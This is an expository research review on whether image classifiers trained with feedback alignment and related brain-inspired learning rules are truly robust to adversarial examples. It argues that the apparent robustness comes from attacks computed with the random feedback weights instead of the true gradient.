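# Adversarial robustness of networks trained with feedback alignment and other biologically plausible learning rules

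## Learning rules and adversarial attacks

Backpropagation (BP) is the standard learning rule for training artificial neural networks. It calculates how much each weight contributed to the network's error and adjusts the weight to reduce that error. Neuroscientists have long doubted that a brain could carry out the same computation, and researchers have proposed other learning rules that drop some of its less plausible requirements. Several groups working on these alternatives have reported that, unexpectedly, their image classifiers are harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to make the network misclassify them.

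A network trained with a more brain-like learning rule may stay accurate under adversarial attack because it is harder to fool, or only because it is harder to attack by the usual method. That method follows a gradient, and a network trained with an unusual rule may provide a bad one. An experiment that runs only the usual attack cannot distinguish the two cases, because accuracy stays high in both. Distinguishing them requires some detail about what the learning rules compute and what information the attacks use.

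### Backpropagation and weight transport

A layered classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and passes it through $L$ layers. With $h_0 = x$, layer $l$ computes

$$a_l = W_l h_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad h_l = \phi(a_l),$$

where $W_l$ is a matrix of weights, $b_l$ a vector of biases and $\phi$ a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score per class, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities $p$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a single number for how wrong the output is; with the common cross-entropy loss it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Training lowers the average loss over the training images.

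BP does this with the chain rule. Let $\delta_l$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $a_l$. At the output $\delta_L = p - y$, where $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The errors of the earlier layers follow one from the next:

$$\delta_l = \left(W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1}\right) \odot \phi'(a_l), \qquad \Delta W_l = -\eta\,\delta_l\,h_{l-1}^{\top}.$$

Here $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication and $\eta$ is the learning rate. One more step of the same recursion gives the true input gradient, $\nabla_x\mathcal{L} = W_1^{\top}\delta_1$, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. Training does not need this gradient, but an attacker can use it.

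The term $W_{l+1}^{\top}$ makes BP hard to reconcile with biology. To send errors back, BP needs the transpose of the weights that carried activity forward. A computer can reread those weights from memory, but a synapse transmits in only one direction, so a brain would need separate feedback connections whose strengths matched the forward ones. This is the weight transport problem, which Liao, Leibo and Poggio (2015), in *How Important Is Weight Symmetry in Backpropagation?*, considered the crux of BP's implausibility. BP also requires different computations in the forward and backward passes and must store errors separately from activities. A second "error network" could handle both, but it would still have no known way of learning the first network's weights. Li and Benna (2024), in *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry*, also point to measurements of local cortical circuits, where some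 connected pairs of neurons have a link in only one direction, and where links run both ways, their strengths are far from the perfect correlation that BP assumes.

### Feedback without the transposed weights

Feedback alignment (FA) removes weight transport in the bluntest way available. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, replaced each transposed weight matrix with a matrix $B_{l+1}$ of the same shape, which they filled with random numbers before training and then left alone:

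$$\delta_l^{\mathrm{FA}} = \left(B_{l+1}\,\delta_{l+1}^{\mathrm{FA}}\right) \odot \phi'(a_l).$$

The error still travels backwards layer by layer. Direct feedback alignment (DFA), which Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, sends the output error straight to every hidden layer:

$$\delta_l^{\mathrm{DFA}} = \left(B_l\,\delta_L\right) \odot \phi'(a_l).$$

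Each $B_l$ now has one row per unit in layer $l$ and one column per class. The weight update has the same form as in BP but uses the new $\delta_l$, and the output layer still receives its exact gradient. In a network with one hidden layer, FA and DFA are the same rule. In deeper networks, DFA has the practical advantage that it can compute $\delta_l$ before the backward computation in the layers above is finished.

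Sign-symmetric feedback is a compromise. It uses the FA recursion, but each feedback weight takes the sign of the corresponding forward weight and ignores its size. Liao and colleagues defined the three variants that later robustness studies use:

- Uniform sign-concordant feedback (uSF): $B_l = \mathrm{sign}(W_l^{\top})$, so all feedback weights have the same size.
- Fixed random magnitude (frSF): $B_l = |R_l| \odot \mathrm{sign}(W_l^{\top})$, with random sizes $R_l$ drawn once, before training.
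- Batchwise random magnitude (brSF): the same formula, with new sizes drawn after every weight update.

All three rules still transport one bit per weight, because the sign of each feedback weight has to change whenever the sign of its forward weight does. Li and Benna note that nobody has shown how a plausible biological mechanism would copy even that one bit. The rules are also unstable unless training is modified. In the experiments of Liao and colleagues, plain uSF had an error of 90% on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, which is no better than guessing. The error fell to 19.3% after they normalised the activity in each layer and kept only the sign of each weight's gradient. BP with the same two changes had an error of 17.9%. Across 15 datasets, they found that performance depended strongly on the signs of the feedback weights and hardly at all on their sizes.

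That a network can learn anything from fixed random feedback is surprising, and the explanation matters for what follows. Take a linear network with one hidden layer, $h = W_1x$, an output $W_2h$ and a squared-error loss, so that $\delta$ is the output minus the target. BP would send $W_2^{\top}\delta$ to the hidden layer, and FA sends $B\delta$. The two vectors lie within 90° of each other if

$$\delta^{\top} W_2 B\,\delta > 0,$$

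and Lillicrap and colleagues observed that any $B$ will do as long as this holds on average. At the start nothing guarantees it, and the angle they measured averaged about 90°. But the first update adds $-\eta B\delta x^{\top}$ to $W_1$, which shifts the hidden activity for that input by $-\eta\|x\|^2B\delta$. The next update of $W_2$ is $-\eta\,\delta h^{\top}$, so if the error has not changed much in between, it contains the term $\eta^2\|x\|^2\,\delta\delta^{\top}B^{\top}$. This term contributes $\eta^2\|x\|^2\|\delta\|^2\|B\delta\|^2$ to the left-hand side above, and that amount cannot be negative. The forward weights therefore drift towards the transpose of the feedback weights, and the random feedback becomes useful although it never changes. On handwritten digits, a network with 1,000 hidden units reached a mean test error of 2.1% with FA and 2.4% with BP.

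*Align, then memorise* (Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2020) showed that DFA trains shallow networks in two phases. The forward weights first align with the feedback, then lose some of that alignment as they fit the data. In the paper's experiments, four-layer networks trained from different starting weights with the same feedback matrices ended with weights that had a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 1 (1 means the same direction). Under BP, the similarity was at most 0.01. The feedback matrices thus pull the network towards a particular region of solutions, so the learning rule could affect how easily the trained network can be fooled. The experiment does not show whether that region is more robust.

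Alignment does not always occur, either. *How and When Random Feedback Works* (2021) describes earlier theoretical work on networks with far more parameters than the data require, in which FA drives the training error to zero although the forward and feedback weights may never align. Alignment is also poor in large convolutional networks. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019) reports angles above 80° for most layers of two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, after training with FA, so the error signal in those layers is close to perpendicular to the true one.

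Three other families of biologically motivated rules appear in the robustness literature. Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between two neurons when they are active together, and in its basic form uses no error signal. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and the network settles into a state with small prediction errors before its weights change. Equilibrium propagation lets a network with two-way connections settle twice, once freely and once with its output nudged towards the correct answer, and adjusts the weights according to the difference between the two settled states.

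### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is an image $x'$ that the network misclassifies and that satisfies

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every pixel } i.$$

The perturbation size $\epsilon$ limits how much an attacker can alter an image. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on images altered by a stated attack at a stated $\epsilon$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. High accuracy at such a size is a sign that the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist. The largest $\epsilon$ tested was 0.1 in *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* (Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, 2021), 0.5 in *Sign-Symmetry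 Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners* (Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi, 2025), and 1 in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport* (Akrout, 2019).

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. For a small change $v$ the loss rises by approximately $v^{\top}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$. If no entry of $v$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, this quantity is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient's sign:

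$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x,y)\right).$$

The approximation holds only near $x$, so a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time and clips the result back into the permitted range:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\!\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x^{(t)},y)\right)\right).$$

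Akrout ran ten such steps, using the attack's older name, the basic iterative method. Berriche and colleagues ran five, with $\alpha = \epsilon/3$, and acknowledged that they had prioritized computational efficiency over attack strength.

Both formulas contain $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$, and an attack on a network trained with FA can use either of two gradients for this term. The true input gradient is computed with the forward weights. The feedback-path gradient is computed by propagating the error back to the input through the feedback matrices, as in training. Only the true input gradient is the derivative of the loss. An attack that uses the feedback-path gradient may fail even when there are adversarial examples near the image, which is a form of gradient masking.

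In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and usually follows a gradient, using FGSM, PGD or a related method. The attacker can always compute the true input gradient from the forward weights alone, whatever rule trained the network. A test that uses the feedback-path gradient instead is therefore weaker than a true white-box attack.

A transfer attack does not use the target's gradient. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a different network, for instance one trained with BP, and tests them on the target. If the examples fool the target, it is vulnerable, but if they fail, the target may be robust or may just have different weaknesses from the other network.

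Gradient-free attacks query the target and look only at its outputs. (Many papers call both these and transfer attacks black-box attacks.) Three of them recur in tests of biologically plausible rules:

- Square changes square patches at random positions, within the budget $\epsilon$, and keeps a change when the network's scores move towards a mistake.
- Boundary begins with a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies, and moves it towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label.
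- HopSkipJump also works from the predicted label alone, but it uses batches of queries near the decision boundary to estimate which way the boundary faces, and so needs far fewer queries.

The Square attack uses the network's output scores to search for an adversarial example within a fixed perturbation budget. Boundary and HopSkipJump use only the predicted class and look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. None of the three receives a gradient from the network, so a misleading feedback path cannot affect them.

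### The accuracy gap

Random feedback raises test error slightly on easy tasks and much more on harder ones. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout measured this in 2021 with BioTorch, their open-source library for these learning rules. For a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, the test error was 0.9% with BP, 1.7% with FA and 1.6% with DFA. For a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, it was 8.6% with BP, 32.2% with FA and 45.9% with DFA, but only 10.1% with uSF. Part of the gap came from the optimiser, as the DFA error dropped to 32.2% with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

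ImageNet, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, is the standard large-scale test. The table gives ResNet-18's top-1 error, the percentage of images for which its top prediction is wrong, in three studies: *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019), the BioTorch benchmark (2021) and the paper by Li and Benna (2024).

| Learning rule | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
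| BP | 30.1 | 30.4 | 30.3 |
| FA | 97.4 | 85.3 | – |
| DFA | – | 82.5 | – |
| Sign-symmetric (uSF in 2021) | 39.2 | 35.0 | 35.4 |
| frSF | – | 36.5 | – |
| brSF | – | 37.2 | – |
| Weight mirror (learned feedback) | 30.2 | – | – |
| Kolen–Pollack (learned feedback) | 29.2 | – | – |
| Product feedback alignment | – | – | 30.7 to 31.5 |

The BP figures agree closely, but the two FA figures are twelve points apart, probably because of differences in the training recipe. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout found the choice of initial weights and optimiser unusually important for these rules. The last three rows are for rules in which the feedback adapts. The weight mirror injects noise into the network to estimate the forward weights, and the Kolen–Pollack rule applies matching updates to the forward and feedback weights until they agree. Product feedback alignment routes the error through an extra population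 of neurons, using two feedback matrices. Neither matrix is symmetric to the forward weights, but their product comes to approximate the transpose of the forward weights.

Work from 2026 has narrowed the gap between random feedback and BP without closing it. In *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026) traced much of the problem to successive FA gradients being too similar. In a network with four convolutional layers, 100 successive FA gradients spanned an effective dimension of about 12, while BP came close to the maximum of 100. This left too few directions for alignment to continue. They countered this with batch normalisation and Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of an update across its directions. Together, these raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with FA on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes,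 from 0.7% to 24.3%. The best BP setting reached 50.0%.

The newest results on full ImageNet are in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the fixed matrix $B_l$ with the derivative of a small auxiliary network that learns to predict the label from layer $l$'s activity. With a ResNet-32, this nonlinear DFA reached 61.3% accuracy, against 44.2% for ordinary DFA and 69.2% for BP. With a small vision transformer, nonlinear DFA reached 66.3%, ordinary DFA 0.7% and BP 73.6%. Comparing these results with the table favors both forms of DFA, because Lin and colleagues divided each network into three modules and used ordinary gradients inside each one. Accuracy drops as the number of modules grows. On CIFAR-10, ordinary DFA fell from 72.7% with four modules to 60.6% with sixteen.

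The review *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) likewise concludes from the older results that plain FA does not scale as well as BP, and that restoring a weaker form of weight symmetry recovers most of the lost performance. This is a problem for robustness because a rule does well on hard tasks to the extent that its feedback path approximates the true gradient, and a good approximation is just as useful to an attacker. The networks whose feedback is most likely to mislead a gradient attack are therefore those with the worst clean accuracy.

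Low clean accuracy also distorts the comparison. Random guessing on Tiny ImageNet gives 0.5% accuracy, so an attack can barely lower the accuracy of a network that starts at 0.7%, and a plot of its accuracy against $\epsilon$ would be nearly flat. A flat curve indicates robustness only if it starts high, so a fair test has to compare networks with similar clean accuracy or at least report each network's clean accuracy.

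## How random feedback weights mislead a gradient-based attack

A network can start with high accuracy and keep it under attack only because the attack moved the pixels in the wrong direction. Networks trained with random feedback are especially open to this mistake, since the matrices that carried errors backwards during training can end up steering the attack too. Yet those matrices play no part in classification. A trained classifier computes its scores from the image, the forward weights and the biases, and from nothing else. One could delete the feedback matrices after the last weight update, and every prediction would stay the same. The true input gradient, $g = W_1^{\top}\delta_1$, therefore does not depend on them either, and an attacker who knows the forward weights needs only one ordinary backward pass to compute it. Reusing the backward pass from training gives the feedback-path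 gradient instead:

$$\tilde g = B_1\,\delta_1^{\mathrm{FA}}.$$

If the signs of $\tilde g$ and $g$ agree on only about half of the pixels, the attack pushes the other half the wrong way. Accuracy then hardly drops, whether or not there are adversarial examples nearby.

An attacker does not need the feedback matrices, so hiding them would not help. Hiding the forward weights would help, but in a white-box test the attacker has them by definition. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, adopts the principle from cryptography that a tester should assume the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, except for small secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract.

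The mistake is easy to make because software computes $\tilde g$ by default. In BioTorch, each layer uses $W$ in its forward pass and $B$ in its backward pass, so an off-the-shelf attack that requests the input gradient gets $\tilde g$, with no warning that it is not the derivative of the loss. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout expected attacks to use these gradients, and suggested that the noise in them could make white-box attacks less effective. Akrout had written in 2019 that an attacker could compute the perturbation through either set of weights, and his experiment, which the next section describes, used the random ones.

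The last step of the feedback path uses $B_1$ to carry $\delta_1$ back to the pixels. Training does not use this step because pixels have no weights to update, so $B_1$ never influences the forward weights. In the other layers, FA pulls $W_{l+1}$ towards the transpose of $B_{l+1}$ by changing the activity of layer $l$. For the first layer, that activity is the image, which training cannot change. A random $B_1$ therefore remains unrelated to $W_1^{\top}$ however well the later layers align. If the network is fully connected and the entries of $B_1$ are independent Gaussian numbers, $\tilde g$ points in a random direction in pixel space. Sign-symmetric feedback avoids this problem because its $B_1$ copies the signs of $W_1$. An attack that uses $W_1^{\top}$ for the last step also avoids it.

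### How much a wrong direction costs the attacker

A linear example shows the size of the effect. Let $s$ be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that the network makes a mistake when $s$ is positive. Suppose that near the image $x$, which has $d$ pixel values, this score is linear with gradient $g$:

$$s(x+v) = s(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i v_i.$$

With two classes, $g$ has the same direction as the gradient of the loss. A sign attack along $g$ sets $v_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ and shifts the score by

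$$\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|.$$

No other perturbation within the budget produces a larger shift. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this sum in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why tiny changes can fool a classifier. If the average size of the entries is $m$, the shift is $\epsilon m d$, which grows with the number of pixels $d$ even though no single pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

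A sign attack along $\tilde g$ shifts the score by

$$\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|\,a_i, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde g_i),$$

where $a_i$ is $+1$ if the two signs agree and $-1$ if they do not. When the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel. The expected shift is zero, and its standard deviation is $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. If all the $|g_i|$ are equal, this typical shift is a fraction $1/\sqrt{d}$ of what the true gradient achieves. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image (MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits), that is 1/28. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values it is about 1/55, and for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours about 1/388. Half of the time, the shift even favours the correct class.

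On MNIST, an attack with random signs and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 typically moves the score about as far as a correct attack with an $\epsilon$ of 0.0036, which is less than one grey level in an 8-bit image. Unequal entries make the random attack slightly more effective, because fewer pixels account for most of the sum and the cancellation is less complete. With Gaussian entries, its effect on MNIST rises from 1/28 to about 1/22 of the correct attack's.

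A perturbation with random signs is just noise, and resistance to noise is very weak evidence of resistance to an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST in the ordinary way, and it misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. When they trained on images with a random $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ added to each pixel, the error was still 86.2%.

Feedback that partly aligns with the forward weights gives the attacker more. Suppose that each pair $(g_i, \tilde g_i)$ comes from a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and that the angle between the two gradients is $\theta$, so the correlation within each pair is $\cos\theta$. Then $g_i$ equals a multiple of $\tilde g_i$ plus an independent remainder. The remainder contributes nothing on average, which leaves

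$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde g_i)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[|g_i|\right]} = \cos\theta.$$

The expected share of the full shift is therefore $\cos\theta$. The last column of the table shows how much larger $\epsilon$ must be for the misdirected attack to match the correct one, as long as the score stays linear.

| Angle between the gradients | Signs that agree | Share of the full shift | Factor on $\epsilon$ |
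|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 45° | 75% | 71% | 1.4 |
| 60° | 67% | 50% | 2 |
| 80° | 56% | 17% | 5.8 |
| 88° | 51% | 3% | 29 |

The attack may still work when the two gradients are 80° apart, which is nearly perpendicular. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how accurate a gradient has to be for a single FGSM step on ImageNet. They set a randomly chosen 20% of the signs correctly and left the rest to chance. This gives an expected 20% of the full effect, slightly more than an angle of 80° would. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, the step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 images. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers fail under such small perturbations that a fifth of the full effect is often enough. An angle of 80° between the *input* gradients would therefore be weak protection on large images.

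The published angles above 80° for ResNets trained with FA are for gradients of the weights, not of the input. According to *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (2026), task accuracy and the cosine between the FA and BP gradients have been the standard measures of feedback alignment since the first papers. That cosine describes how well the hidden layers receive their training signal. It can be high while the FA and BP input gradients remain nearly perpendicular, because $B_1$ is unaligned. In 784 dimensions, two random directions are typically within about 2° of a right angle.

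Taking more steps does not necessarily correct the attack's direction. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, but it uses the same $B_1$ every time, so $\tilde g$ barely changes in a region where the network is nearly linear. The steps then push the input toward the same wrong corner of the permitted range. If the feedback matrices were redrawn at every step, their errors would partly cancel over many steps, but all the standard rules keep them fixed after training.

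### Is it gradient masking?

Gradient masking is apparent robustness that arises because the gradient used by the attack is uninformative, although adversarial examples exist. Its best-known catalogue is from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year and whose inventors claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masking. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The catalogue has three categories, each with its own remedy:

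- Shattered gradients do not exist or are incorrect, because the network contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. The remedy is to run the forward pass exactly and to replace the troublesome operation with a smooth approximation in the backward pass only.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or the input at test time, so a gradient from one random draw is a poor estimate. The attacker averages over many draws.
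- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computations, for instance a defence that runs an optimisation loop on each image before classifying it. The attacker changes variables so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

Whether random feedback belongs on this list is disputed. Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, call it a source of obfuscation outside the three categories. Their evidence comes from small convolutional networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in discrete pulses. They replaced the transposed weights in the backward pass with fixed random matrices, one layer after another, and ran FGSM each time. The attack weakened as the number of random matrices grew, and its strength levelled off at four matrices. This result matches the linear example's prediction and led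 them to build a corrected attack that computes its gradient with the forward weights.

The misleading gradients in a feedback-path attack don't fit the category of shattered gradients, even though that category includes "incorrect" ones. All three categories locate the problem in the function that the attacker wants to fool: it has a step in it, changes at random, or is too deep to differentiate reliably. A non-spiking network trained with FA has none of these properties. It is an ordinary differentiable function, and its exact gradient is available without extra computation. Like the remedy for shattered gradients, the feedback-path attack keeps the exact forward pass and replaces something in the backward pass, but the remedy replaces a useless derivative with a useful approximation, whereas the attack replaces a good derivative with a bad one.

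The classification in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), fits the case better. It separates failures that come from the model and its loss from failures in how the tester runs the attack. The second group includes the non-adaptive attack, in which the tester computes the gradient on a stand-in that leaves out part of the real target. In their example, a defence compressed each image before classifying it, and the evaluation removed the compression step before computing the gradient. A feedback-path attack also computes its gradient on a stand-in, one with the wrong weights in the backward pass.

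On balance, random feedback is better described as making the attacker compute the attack wrongly than as a fourth kind of masking. "Masking" suggests a property of the network that an attacker must find a clever way around, while here the attacker only has to apply the chain rule. Spiking networks are a partial exception. A spike has no useful derivative, so even an attack with the correct weights needs a smooth substitute, whose error adds to any error from random feedback. An attacker who could use only the backward pass built into a chip would also be limited to $\tilde g$, but that attacker does not know the weights, so the attack is not white-box.

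### Warning signs in published results

A reader can often detect a failed attack from the reported numbers alone. Athalye and colleagues listed five patterns that indicate gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues included them in a longer checklist. Most of these patterns indicate masking because an attacker with more information or a larger budget can always imitate one with less.

A white-box attacker can do anything that an attacker without the weights can do, so if a gradient-free attack or a transfer attack succeeds more often than a gradient attack, the gradient attack is missing adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison image by image as well as on average, because there should be very few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. For the same reason, a ten-step attack should succeed more often than a one-step attack, and random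 sampling within the permitted range should not find errors that a gradient attack missed. If the feedback-path gradient is close to random, an attack that follows it is little more than a single random sample, so all of these comparisons may give the opposite result.

The other patterns concern the perturbation size $\epsilon$. Every perturbation allowed at one $\epsilon$ is also allowed at a larger one, so accuracy under a competent attack should never rise as $\epsilon$ grows, and at some point it has to collapse. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, that point comes at an $\epsilon$ of 0.5 at the latest, where the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square because no pixel value is further than 0.5 from the middle of the range. The classifier then has to give all the images the same label, so with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy can be no higher than 10% for any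 network and any learning rule.

The limit holds for the best possible attack, and a particular attack may leave accuracy above it. FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, so it does not produce the grey image even with the true gradient. A result above the limit still shows that the reported accuracy is not the network's robust accuracy. This applies to Akrout's FA network, which stayed near 97% on MNIST up to an $\epsilon$ of 1. On natural images, high accuracy is suspect at a much smaller $\epsilon$. Carlini and colleagues note that an $\epsilon$ of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, although people can often still read MNIST digits at 0.3.

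These signs detect gross failures but can miss moderate ones. If the feedback is at 60° to the true gradient, which is more plausible for sign-symmetric rules than for FA, the attack has half its proper strength. More steps may still help, and accuracy still falls as $\epsilon$ grows, so the curve looks healthy. But it is stretched to the right by a factor of two, and a reader would conclude that the network tolerates perturbations twice as large as it really does. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) use defences that add noise to the network to argue against treating the five patterns as a sufficient test.

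A more demanding check is to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) do this for one image at a time in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They draw random points well inside the permitted range around the image and others on its edge, then replace only the network's last layer with one trained to tell the two groups apart without error. The points on the edge are now adversarial examples by construction, so an attack that finds none fails the test. Sampling about as many random points as the attack uses shows how hard the task was. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test.

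The test suits networks trained with random feedback because the retained layers keep their feedback matrices. If $\tilde g$ is close to a random direction, the attack should find the planted examples hardly more often than random sampling does. If the attack fails the test, its results can't be used to judge whether the original network is vulnerable, so the network may still be robust.

### An earlier biologically inspired defence

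Two years before Akrout's experiment, biology had inspired a defence that failed for a related reason. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, March 2017) based its defence on dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's input. Active currents in the dendrites limit the neuron to adding up between about ten and a few hundred inputs linearly, and make parts of the dendrite behave like switches. If adversarial examples arise because networks add up many small changes, as in the sum $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, then switch-like units should block them.

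They trained networks by BP with an added penalty that pushed each unit towards the flat, saturated parts of its activation function. On MNIST, FGSM with an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to between 0% and 6%, while the saturated networks stayed above 94%. Networks trained on FGSM examples reached between 82% and 91%.

Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They trained their own saturated networks, reproduced the effect, and examined the gradients. In the network with sigmoid units, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero. Because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM left these images unchanged and the network classified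 them as before. The attack succeeded on 62% of the remaining images.

To correct this, they made the sigmoids less steep only when computing the gradient. This hardly changed the units' activity but brought the gradient back into a range that a computer can represent. They then tested the original saturated network on the resulting images. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on, they scaled down the output layer's activity instead. The table gives accuracy in percent.

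| Saturated network | Original study: clean | Original study: FGSM | Reply: clean | Reply: FGSM | Reply: stabilised FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.0 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1.7 |
| ReLU | 95.2 | 94.6 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 8.4 |
| Convolutional | 99.3 | 98.5 | – | – | – |

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and could not rule out differences between their networks and the originals. They concluded that the originals' robustness had not yet been distinguished from the effects of numerical limitations, but they did not claim to have broken the original networks.

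The original study was reasonably careful for its time. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks, and in some cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, the network still gave the right answer after 30 million steps. But these attacks had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so they could always have succeeded, for example by replacing the 3 with a 7. Their failure was one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed a year later.

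They also observed that as they moved gradually from an image of one digit to an image of another, a saturated network's output stayed constant for long stretches and then switched abruptly. They took this flatness as a likely source of robustness, which is plausible because flatness deprives a gradient attack of information. But an image's robustness depends on its distance from the nearest point, in any direction, where the output switches, and a zero gradient does not measure that distance.

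The saturated networks and the networks trained with FA mislead an attack in different ways. With a saturated network, the attack uses the correct gradient formula, but the computer rounds the result to zero. With a network trained with FA, the formula contains the feedback matrices where it should contain the forward weights. Substituting the forward weights fixes only this second problem, and a network can have both.

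Numerical masking can occur in networks that have no defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. Standard white-box attacks failed on the three convolutional networks, even with unlimited perturbations, because numerical instability turned the gradients into zeros. Changing the attack's loss function solved the problem.

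Feedback alignment may make the same instability more likely. When Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with DFA and plain stochastic gradient descent, the forward weights of the first layers grew far larger than the feedback weights. In a network without normalisation layers, such growth could saturate the units or the output probabilities. A sound attack on a network trained with random feedback therefore computes the gradient with the forward weights and checks how many of the gradient's entries are exactly zero.

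## First robustness claims for feedback alignment networks

Akrout reported the first published attacks on networks trained with FA in a short NeurIPS workshop paper in 2019. The attacks followed the feedback path. As far as he knew, nobody had attacked a network without weight transport before. He wrote in the abstract that such networks can be harder to fool, "providing actual robustness". In 2021, he and Albert Jiménez Sanfiz cited this finding as established and tested five alternatives to BP against a wider set of attacks, two of which used no gradient.

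### LeNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Akrout reasoned that gradient attacks might do little damage to FA networks because the attacks need an accurate gradient and FA computes only a rough one. The attacks could fail for this reason even if every image had adversarial examples close by.

He trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, once with BP and once with FA. He then ran three attacks at perturbation sizes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1: FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM) and a momentum version of FGSM called MI-FGSM. The two iterative attacks took ten steps. MI-FGSM accumulates the gradients of successive steps,

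$$u^{(t+1)} = \mu\,u^{(t)} + \frac{\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x^{(t)},y)}{\left\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x^{(t)},y)\right\|},$$

and moves the image along the sign of $u^{(t+1)}$. Akrout set $\mu$ to 0.8. Momentum smooths out errors that vary from step to step, but it can't remove an error that comes from the same feedback matrices every time. (As printed, his formula moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in each step and never clips the total, so MI-FGSM may have exceeded its nominal budget.)

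On MNIST, the BP network's accuracy fell to about zero as $\epsilon$ grew. The FA network's accuracy stayed at about 97% under all three attacks and at every $\epsilon$. The abstract gives the accuracies as 98% for FA and 0.03% for BP. The FA network had high clean accuracy, so poor clean accuracy cannot explain its flat curve.

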